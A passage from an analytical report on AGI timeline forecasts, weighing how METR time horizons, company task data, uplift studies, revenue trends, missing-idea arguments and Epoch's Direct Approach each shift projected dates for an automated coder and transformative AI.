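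The horizons moved much more. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. If the human times have a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. Stronger people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, making the hard tasks look shorter than they are. Horizons would then have been growing faster than METR's figures suggest, and correcting the bias would bring forecast dates forward.

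Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

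If Fithian is right, METR's chart understates the recent speed-up in AI progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Most of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 was on the flat part of Fithian's scale. The 18-fold rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 was on the part where each step is hard, and it took seven months less.

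The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than the measurements of how long people take on them. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend was steeper. A forecaster who trusts the doubling time therefore has to believe that METR chose the right tasks.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR chose the wrong tasks, drawing partly on METR's own published list of limitations. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. The AI never has to deal with other agents, few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. In his view, the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace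 knowledge workers.

Witkin's list is good evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and real ability, but it is little evidence about whether that gap is growing. METR's tasks were artificial in 2024 as well, and a model that improved only at artificial tasks would have disappointed its users by now. The lack of tasks where a single mistake can ruin the work is the item most likely to make the gap grow, because a year-long project has far more points where that can happen than an hour-long one.

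### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The best data on real research tasks come from the AI companies. In September OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates for January to July on its researchers' own tasks. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI then published a longer series in November with a revised method.

Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these charts to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Based on benchmarks, he would expect horizons 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

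Those benchmark horizons are also estimates, which Naam gets from a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. Some of the gap also comes from a difference in units. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows the work could be up to ten times faster. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a gap of about 3x, which is close to Redwood Research's estimate. Naam acknowledges the unit problem and points out that exponential growth closes even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings.

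His claim about growth matters more for the date of AGI. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening. Because Google's chart covers only one period, all the evidence for this comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Anyone can turn those four percentages into rough horizons:

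1. Convert each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For October this gives −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones.
2. Place each group at the middle of its range on a log scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones. The lengths are one doubling apart, so in October each doubling of length lowered the log-odds by 0.46.
3. Extend the line to the success rate you want. At 50% the log-odds are zero, which is 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours.

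| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data support both sides, because real horizons have kept pace with METR's tasks at 35% success but, as Naam says, have barely moved at 80%. Each doubling of task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but only 0.46 by October, so agents have improved a lot on long tasks and very little on short ones.

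The bottom row is the least reliable because it extrapolates from OpenAI's percentages, which describe tasks of two to eight hours, to tasks of about 15 minutes. The top row hardly depends on the fitted line. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could handle at success rates in that range at least doubled within seven months.

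These rows lead to very different forecasts. The next table starts from the October horizons and projects when horizons on real work would reach one month (167 hours) and one year (2,000 hours). It first uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, which assumes a fixed gap, and then the doubling time from OpenAI's data.

| Success rate | Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
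| 50% | 3.6 months | August 2028 | September 2029 |
| 50% | 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |
| 80% | 3.6 months | July 2029 | August 2030 |
| 80% | 19 months | 2041 | 2046 |

If the gap is fixed, every date is still no later than the end of 2030. If it grows as slowly as the 50% data suggest, the dates move back by 9 to 14 months. The 80% data, taken at face value, put even the one-month horizon in the 2040s, so on those data short timelines depend on the belief that benchmarks measure real ability.

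So it matters why agents still fail at short tasks. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible as described. Then no agent can succeed at more than 85% of them, and an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon would then stay short for a long time, even as agents improved. Naam allows for this and says his conclusions hardly change. A company that wants to do without programmers also can't ignore these failures entirely, since a human programmer would ask what an unclear request meant.

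Other features of OpenAI's data could hide growth. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents get better, which holds the success rate down. The overall rate also depends on the mix of work. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, between August and October agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If staff moved their agents from writing summaries to building infrastructure, the overall rate would fall with no change in ability. TechRadar also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people then have to fix, so the success rates may overstate ability.

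### Timing programmers instead of models

Studies of uplift, which is how much faster AI makes people at their own work, avoid the question of whether test tasks resemble real ones. In METR's first uplift study, in early 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

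The models of the time had 50% horizons of around an hour on METR's tasks, so they did respectably on a benchmark without speeding the developers up at all. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is a reason for caution about staff surveys, including the Anthropic surveys in Kokotajlo's uplift estimate.

METR's later study estimated a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low, partly because of who took part. Developers could also hold back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most, since they might have had to do them without it. It is also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer runs several agents on different tasks at once.

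These two studies don't give forecasters a growth rate. Uplift was about 0.84x in the first study, so uplift minus 1, the quantity Kokotajlo extrapolates, was negative, and repeatedly doubling a negative number can't produce 19. The studies do show that the effect of AI on real work has improved since early 2025, and that Kokotajlo's figure of 2x for present uplift is well above anything METR has measured in a controlled study.

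OpenAI's November figures come from a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer to one question was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as a full team without agents, the uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. That happens to match Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour, but it relies on the opinions of people who like their tools.

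METR has begun to try a design that avoids some of these problems. In a pilot from 30 November, which appears in its *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes, every participant had eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so participants couldn't hold back a task or end up working without AI. The method measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one, so repeating it with each new release would show directly whether gains in real work are keeping up with gains in benchmark scores.

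### Forecasting without time horizons

The most direct way to test how much a forecast depends on time horizons is to remove them. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026. It added two other ways of setting the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, because the required horizon and the shape of the horizon curve were both very uncertain.

One method uses coding uplift and is the full version of the three-input calculation that gave May 2028. The forecaster specifies today's uplift and how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling. The model then calculates the capability level at which AI can do every coding task. The forecasters gave this method the most weight because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder implies than what horizon or revenue.

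The other uses revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay for what AI does for them and don't pay for its test scores. It has four steps:

1. Fit a curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points.
2. Guess how much revenue the leading developer will have when it has just built an Automated Coder.
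3. Read off the index score at which the curve reaches that revenue.
4. Use the rest of the model to find when the index will reach that score.

With the index rising 15 points a year, the fitted curve implies revenue growth of 10x a year. Anthropic's revenue has grown that fast for several years. The forecasters expect a slowdown soon and use a present growth rate of 5x to 7x a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months, so the guess in step 2 only needs to be roughly right.

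A constant error in the index wouldn't change the revenue method's forecast date. If every model's score were 20 points too high, the whole curve would shift by 20 points. Other errors could change the date, and the forecasters list some of them. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers, or by charging a higher margin, without its models getting any better. Revenue might also stop growing exponentially with capability. A company could also sell a great deal of AI to programmers without its models being able to replace them.

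The three methods gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised the forecasters. Their overall medians came out slightly earlier than before. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had basically agreed independently, and became a little more confident. This report therefore classifies the belief that time horizons measure real ability as minor for the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

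He also used the scenario *AI 2027* as a check. In it, the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. The forecasters estimate that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on what they count. At 75%, the 21 months become 28 and the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028.

### Are these really three methods?

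Three estimates that agree are much stronger evidence if their errors are independent. If each method is typically wrong by 18 months and the errors are independent, the average of the three is typically wrong by about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that figure is 17 months, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

A high correlation is likely, partly because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

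The three alternatives to benchmark-based forecasts still depend partly on benchmarks. The revenue curve takes index scores as its input. The uplift method uses Anthropic's version of the same index to correct the doubling time in the company's surveys. The comparison with *AI 2027* includes some benchmark predictions. All three methods also use the same projections of compute and staff, so if either grows more slowly than projected, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

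Each method also extends a recent trend until it reaches a guessed level. The trends come from roughly the same two years, when companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. If that scaling gave a temporary boost, it has probably inflated horizons, uplift and revenue together, and their agreement would show only that the boost was real.

The forecasters' disagreements suggest that the inputs depend a lot on who chooses them. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder are more than two years apart, although both use the same three methods and have seen the same evidence. If the methods and evidence determined the date, their medians should be closer. Lifland's extra allowance for mistakes in the model accounts for some of the difference.

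OpenAI's task data provide a check that doesn't use the index or the group's guesses about uplift and revenue, although it still depends on an assumption about what horizon is required. If the 50% figures keep growing at the same pace, they reach a one-month horizon on real research tasks in May 2029 and a one-year horizon in November 2030. Both dates are later than Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, and Lifland's median falls between them. The 80% figures give dates in the 2040s, and seven months of data from one company are not enough to tell which projection is more reliable.

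## Dropping the belief that scale and general methods are enough

OpenAI's agents could keep getting better at longer tasks and still never replace its programmers, if the final step requires an idea that nobody has had. Most of the calculations so far ignore this possibility because they extend a trend until it reaches a target. People who think no new idea is needed often cite the bitter lesson, but it supports them less than they think.

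### What the bitter lesson claims

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that general methods that use more computation are better than programs with human knowledge built in. He thinks only search and learning seem to scale without limit. Researchers keep building in their own knowledge because they tend to plan as if they will always have today's amount of computation, even though it keeps getting cheaper. The built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds them back. In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching a huge number of moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

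Sutton's essay makes no dated predictions, and the progress it describes was slow. Computer Go followed computer chess by 20 years, and statistical methods took decades to dominate language processing after their early successes in speech recognition. Sutton also doesn't claim that researchers already have every general method they need. He describes "AI agents that can discover like we can" as a goal.

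Some people also conclude from the bitter lesson that only computing power matters, not clever algorithms. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AGI, rejects this conclusion in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He argues that someone still has to come up with the general methods, which is a hard problem of its own. He doesn't dispute the lesson itself, yet his median estimate for when AGI arrives is around 2075.

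Sutton has his own doubts about language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he grants that they use massive computation, but says they also take in a lot of human knowledge and can scale only up to the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, Sutton saw no objection in principle, but said that people who start from human knowledge have always ended up locked into it. He also called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which needn't hold for the next 70.

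Sutton still doesn't have a long timeline. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he says that AI does need fancy algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, thinks we still lack an algorithm for continual learning, the ability to go on learning while in use. Updating a whole model on one new example damages what it already knows. Sutton calls this problem curable and hopes to have far better methods within a couple of years. He was talking to investors about a company he had just founded, so we should expect some optimism. But he plainly believes that language models aren't enough and that the missing part may come soon.

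### Short dates without scaling all the way

Some forecasters who take early AGI seriously also give language models a limited role. In 2025 Greenblatt replied to a researcher who didn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that developers got there basically by scaling language models, which leaves about a third to other routes. He hadn't thought the number through and could imagine revising it, though probably not above 90% or below 30%. He also said that his view of AI progress didn't depend much on language models scaling all the way.

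He relies more on two general expectations. He thinks that, whatever the method, developers will first reach each ability by using a great deal of compute, and that a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one. So he gave only about a 10% chance to a sudden jump, equal to two or more years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo was unconvinced by most of the supposed limits of deep learning, because one after another had been overcome in the previous ten years. The exceptions were continual learning and data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data. He thought progress on both might have covered only a small part of the distance to human level, and he didn't know whether the rest would take a few years or much longer.

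But he doubted that AI needs either ability to automate AI research. A company could train models on much longer and more varied tasks, let them keep notes in enormous files, and regularly update their weights with what all the deployed copies had learned. These workarounds might make up for the missing abilities, and he expected the big new ideas to come once AI was speeding up research.

The chance that an idea is missing therefore depends on the milestone. Greenblatt's 65% was for the full automation of AI research. For superintelligence built basically by scaling language models, he guessed about 30%. A forecaster could reasonably think that the Automated Coder needs no new ideas but that an AI that beats top experts at everything needs an important one.

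Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Sutton disagree about what language models can do, but on all three views a short timeline depends on the belief that no missing idea will delay the milestone for long. That can be true because no idea is missing, because the milestone doesn't require the missing idea, or because somebody will find it soon.

### An illustration with one missing idea

The cost of doubting this belief is easy to calculate. The numbers here are an illustration, and nobody has proposed them as a forecast. Let p be the chance of reaching the milestone within n years if no idea is missing, m the chance that one is missing, and r the chance each year that somebody finds it. Then

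chance of the milestone within n years = p × (1 − m × (1 − r)ⁿ)

The term (1 − r)ⁿ is the chance that nobody has found the idea after n years. Suppose p is 60% over four years, m is 50% and r is 10%. The chance that nobody finds the idea is then 0.9⁴, or 66%. Multiplying this by m gives a 33% chance that the idea is missing and still unfound. Multiplying the remaining 67% by p gives 40%.

The table adds a median date for each case. The calculation starts in January 2027 and assumes that if nothing is missing, the milestone has about a 20% chance of arriving each year.

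| Chance an idea is missing | Chance a year of finding it | Milestone within four years | Median | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 60% | January 2030 | Baseline |
| 50% | 20% | 48% | March 2031 | Minor |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | April 2032 | Substantial |
| 50% | 3% | 33% | September 2034 | Substantial |
| 100% | 10% | 21% | May 2035 | Substantial |
| 90% | 3% | 12% | 2046 | Decisive |

Someone who sees a 50% chance that an idea is missing must still put the chance of AGI within the four years at 30% or more, however hard the idea would be to find, because there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing. Their median stays at or before 2036 as long as the yearly chance of finding the idea is at least 1.2%, compared with about 8% if they were certain that one was missing. The belief therefore determines whether timelines are short only for people who are both fairly sure that something is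 missing and pessimistic about finding it.

The formula favors short timelines by treating an idea found in the last month as if everyone had known it from the start, although developers would need time to build it into a large model. It also assumes that only one idea is missing. If two were missing, and researchers could look for the second only after finding the first, the 40% would fall to 32%.

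### Demski and Benson-Tilsen

In the summer of 2025, Benson-Tilsen argued about this with Abram Demski, another researcher concerned about AGI, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski initially put the chance of dangerous, broadly superhuman AI by about 2030 at 50% to 60%. Benson-Tilsen put it at 0.5% to 1%.

Demski is a good test case because his timelines change with whom he last talked to. He says his median is decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and only a few years away after talking to Kokotajlo, so the belief about missing ideas is probably decisive for him.

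He did not hold the strong version of the bitter lesson. If training runs grew 568-fold by July 2030 and nothing else changed, he would give superintelligence a chance of 10% at most. He was counting on AI companies to find new methods when the old ones ran into a limit, as they had done twice already:

1. A model that only predicts human text can't be expected to rise much above the people who wrote it.
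2. With ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI added training on human judgements of its answers. That raised the ceiling, because people can recognise a better answer than they could write.
3. In September 2024 came reasoning models, which practise on problems whose answers a program can check. Here the ceiling no longer depends on human judgement at all.

That is about one such change every two years, or a 39% chance of at least one in any given year. We can apply the formula to the five years to 2030 at this rate, keeping p at 60%. The value of m has to be five sixths to give scaling alone the 10% that Demski allowed it. If any change of the kind he described would supply the missing idea, the formula gives 56%, in the middle of his opening range.

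By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. The formula gives 30% if the chance of finding the idea is about 10% a year, which would follow if only one in five of these changes were the right one. The two men agreed that companies will keep having ideas but disagreed about what share of those ideas bring general intelligence closer.

Benson-Tilsen thinks the share is tiny. He argues that general intelligence probably needs several ideas about how minds work, which a computer doesn't contain by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers already have most of these ideas, so he says you should spread your probability for AGI's arrival over a long period. Most researchers never have an idea of this kind, and those who do have struggled for a long time first, so giving people ten times as much free time wouldn't produce such ideas ten times as fast. Companies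 that are working on something else won't produce them by working faster.

Benson-Tilsen had applied the same reasoning to money in his earlier post. A common argument for short timelines is that AI is moving through the possible amounts of compute unusually fast, so the chance of reaching the amount AGI requires is unusually high. He accepts this only if every necessary input is growing. The number of people doing original thinking about intelligence isn't growing nearly as fast as compute, and extra people help very little when one insight depends on another.

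He also warns against assuming that a missing idea is nearly here because everyone can name it. A product can contain some version of an idea without having its full power. Continual learning is an example. According to Javed, the code editor Cursor already updates its autocomplete model with data pooled from many users. But that doesn't let one person teach their own copy something new, which is what Javed and Sutton want.

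Language models need far more text than a child hears, and Demski used to think this showed a basic flaw. Then he read about the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as much language as a person learns from, in which entrants matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concluded that companies could make models much more data-efficient if they tried. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is much worse than current models. The contest is evidence against the claim that these networks can't learn language from human amounts of data. But it doesn't show whether training on that little data could match today's best models, and Demski's hope that a bigger effort would get there is a guess.

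Another participant, Mateusz, objected that Demski had an answer to each shortcoming of language models that anyone named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that capability researchers can try again whenever they fail, so they can deal with problems as they appear. That is a good reason to expect eventual success but a weaker reason to expect it by 2030, because each problem that can't be tackled until the previous one is solved adds time, as the case of two missing ideas shows.

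Benson-Tilsen's 1% chance of success is also hard to defend with this formula. If p is 60%, he has to be more than 98% sure that something is missing, even assuming nobody will ever find it. In his earlier post he claimed that humanity lacks the necessary ideas, "though not super strongly". He would probably also reject the 60% and say that building AGI takes longer than a few years even with all the ideas in hand. That is a separate belief about engineering, and he argues for it much less.

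A commenter on the debate thought both men had picked the wrong weakness. He thought language models were worst at acting over many steps, citing an experiment in which Claude made terrible decisions while running a vending-machine business. He said 8- to 16-hour time horizons on realistic software tasks would change his mind. On METR's tasks, models passed that range during 2026, and the latest horizons are about a working week. But on OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50% horizon in October was about two hours. So whether models have met his condition depends on which tasks count as realistic.

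Demski also expected his forecast to change sharply if AGI hadn't arrived by 2030. Compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for much longer than that, and the absence of AGI by then would be evidence that deep learning isn't the right approach. Benson-Tilsen asked why a forecast should jump from a few years to decades instead of lengthening gradually.

With m at 50% and r at 10%, the formula gives a 33% chance that an idea is missing and still unfound after four years. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, that chance rises to 55% for a forecaster who started with p at 60%, and to 83% for one who started with p at 90%. The more confident a forecaster is now, the more they should change their mind if the milestone doesn't arrive by the date they expected.

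### Software ideas and computing power

The strong version of the bitter lesson also conflicts with the record of how AI has improved. Demski cites an estimate that the compute behind the largest training systems grows about 3.55x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues calculated that software efficiency improves about 3.5x a year. Effective compute is the product of the two, so on a log scale software accounts for about half of its growth. Their range for software was 2x to 37x a year, so its share could be from 35% to 74%. Kwa's inputs for January 2026 are 5x a year for software and 2.6x for compute, which makes software's share 63%.

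By Kwa's figures, if software stopped improving and only compute kept growing, effective compute would grow at 37% of its present pace, so any given increase in it would take about 2.7 times as long. The next table applies this slowdown, starting in January 2027, to the forecasts that the compute slowdown affected earlier.

| Forecast | Median | If software stops improving | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
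| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | November 2027 | March 2029 | Minor |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | January 2029 | May 2032 | Substantial |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | January 2030 | January 2035 | Substantial |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | 2042 | Decisive |

The later dates are probably still too early, because Kwa expects compute to grow more slowly after 2029. A forecaster who took "no new ideas are needed" literally and expected none to arrive would thus have longer timelines than most people who defend short ones. Short forecasts assume a steady supply of new ideas, which is easy to miss because the assumption is built into the growth rate.

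METR's trend since 2019 already includes the moves to chat training and reasoning models. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds time because progress will need more changes of the same kind is counting the same doubt twice. Adding time for missing ideas makes sense only if they are of a kind that progress hasn't required so far.

Benson-Tilsen has such ideas in mind. The software figures can't show whether he is right, because efficiency measures how much less calculation developers need to match an earlier result. It would rise by 3.5x a year even if language models lacked something that no amount of calculation could supply.

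## Dropping the belief that good prediction amounts to understanding

A language model can lack some basic idea about how minds work only if learning to predict text hasn't already taught it that idea. Some people think it has, or eventually will. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) People write what they do because of their thoughts and feelings, so a model that has to guess their next word should work out what those are.

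The full argument runs like this:

1. People and events produce text, so text carries traces of them.
2. A model predicts text better if it represents some of what produced it. This is the weak version of the belief.
3. So the lower a model's prediction error, the more it understands.
4. With low enough error, it has general ability. This is the strong version.
5. It can then also predict what somebody wiser than any real person would do, which takes it past human level.

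There is good evidence for the weak version. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered position.

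The claim that lower error means more understanding is shakier. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained models on directions from New York taxi rides. The models nearly always gave a legal next turn, but the street map their routes implied included streets that don't exist, and they did much worse when the researchers added detours. A model can therefore predict very well on the usual routes even if its implied map is wrong.

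Even in 2023, Sutskever had reservations about the strong version of this belief. He expected training on prediction to go very far, but thought it quite likely that AGI would take a somewhat different form. He thought that if AI disappointed by 2030, the most likely reason would be that it was still unreliable.

### From prediction error to a date

Epoch AI's Direct Approach is the one published timeline model that takes the belief as an explicit input. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out the method, which starts from a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as a model grows:

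error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepMind had estimated the other quantities in 2022 while developing its Chinchilla model. Some error, E, would remain even with infinite N and D, because people can finish a sentence in many ways and no model can predict with certainty which one they will choose. The rest of the error is the gap between the model and one that imitates people perfectly.

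That gap determines how quickly a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. Each token gives an ideal judge a little evidence, equal on average to the gap, g. Reaching 90% confidence takes about 1.76 units of evidence, so

tokens needed = s × 1.76 / g

The slowdown factor, s, accounts for people being worse judges than the ideal one. By DeepMind's figures, Chinchilla's gap was about 0.25, and an ideal judge would have detected it after seven tokens. A person 53 times slower would have needed about 380 tokens, or fewer than 300 words.

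The last step is to choose a length of text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", so if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model must be about as good at science. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Using that as a guide, Epoch AI gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It then projected spending, chip prices and software progress to estimate when a developer could afford the necessary training run.

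Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the gap doubles the text a judge needs. But under DeepMind's scaling law, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much compute, and making the convincing text ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much.

The slowdown factor affects the estimate just as strongly, because a judge who is ten times quicker needs only a tenth of the text. Epoch AI took the factor's median of 53 from an internal poll and called it "perhaps the most subjective" of its parameters. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. For one paper, these values give requirements of 10³⁶ FLOP and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP respectively, so the uncertainty in this one parameter spans more than nine powers of ten. The low end is hardly larger than past training runs, and Epoch AI adjusted its estimates because those runs didn't produce transformative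 AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports what happened when outside readers changed these inputs in Epoch's interactive model.

| Change | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor 5 to 100, instead of about 7 to 430 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Convincing text ten times as long | 2057 |

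Every change in the table moves the median past 2036, so this forecast depends heavily on each of these guesses. Changes in the other direction made much less difference, and the earliest median the readers could produce was 2025. Epoch AI's page now shows a median of 2029.

The scaling law is uncertain as well. Epoch's researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit from points they read off a published chart, and concluded that the formula didn't fit DeepMind's own data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected figures into a separate version of the model, which moved the median from 2054 to 2044.

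Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but doubted the constant slowdown factor, because a judge who knew she was updating too slowly could update faster. He also pointed out that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a glaring mistake, as image generators did with hands. One such mistake would show the judge that the writer was a model, however small its average gap from human writing.

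Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time. The test needs this, because a fake paper can look real to someone who reads it without checking the data. But these advantages bring the judge closer to the ideal one, so the slowdown factor should be small. Lowering it from 53 to 10 raises the compute needed for one paper from 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to 10³⁶ FLOP.

The result is also an upper bound, because AI could automate science long before it could pass for a scientist, just as a program can be excellent at Go without playing like a person. Epoch AI allowed for this by shrinking the distance between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP to five sevenths of its size on a log scale. The choice of five sevenths is another judgement. It lowers a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP to about 10³², which would be reached about four years sooner if effective compute grows 5x a year.

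If indistinguishability doesn't imply competence, the method still gives the compute needed to write 5,600 convincing tokens, but no reason to expect transformative AI at that point. It therefore no longer yields a forecast. A forecaster could keep Epoch's projections of spending and chips, but would need another way to estimate how much compute transformative AI requires, such as a comparison with the brain.

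Dropping this belief doesn't affect forecasts built on capability trends, because none of them uses prediction error as an input. Kokotajlo's uplift formula gives May 2028 whether or not language models understand anything, and once the trend has been measured, a theory of what causes it doesn't change the forecast. The belief therefore matters little to the Automated Coder forecasts until someone gives a reason why the trend would slow if the belief were false.

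### Reinforcement learning and prediction error

When developers improved their models mainly by pretraining, prediction error was a fair guide to general ability. In a November 2025 interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*), Sutskever says that with more pretraining, a model got better at everything more or less uniformly. Developers didn't have to decide what to teach it, because they used all the text they could get.

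The amount of text on the web is limited and grows much more slowly than compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the usual remedies, such as training on the same text more times, made models memorise it, but stronger safeguards against memorising let bigger models keep improving.

Suppose a developer can collect 300 trillion tokens of training text. With DeepMind's figures for the scaling law, even an infinitely large model's output could be distinguished from human writing after about 2,600 tokens, less than half a paper. With Epoch's corrected figures, it would take about 10,000 tokens, almost two papers. So whether there is enough text for the Direct Approach depends on which figures are right, and Epoch's are very uncertain.

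Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which has driven much of the progress since late 2024, rewards a model for getting the answer right rather than for writing like a person. In its simplest form, it applies the grade for the finished answer to every step the model took, and there may be thousands. A model can become much better at programming while its error in predicting web pages stays the same or increases.

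Prediction error has therefore become a worse guide to capability. Two models with the same error can differ enormously at programming if one has had much more practice. Like the Go program, reasoning models are also increasingly competent at things they don't do in a human way. This makes the Direct Approach's upper bound less useful for estimating when AGI will arrive, though it doesn't refute the method, because Epoch AI had said that somebody might find a more efficient route than imitation.

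Some researchers now skip prediction error even when they study pretraining. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple predicted benchmark results directly from the training budget and found that this extrapolated better than a two-stage procedure.

Pretraining still matters because reinforcement learning builds on what the model learned from it. But the companies choose which tasks the model practises, so whether it improves at other tasks depends on how far the practice carries over.

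### LeCun and Sutskever

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks text is the wrong thing to predict. Language is unusually easy to predict, he argues, so a model can master it with little understanding of the physical world. But he doesn't reject the idea that prediction leads to understanding. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that learn from cameras and other sensors to predict the results of their actions.

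Yann LeCun's favourite example is driving. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car. But he said that language models do very well at code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable.

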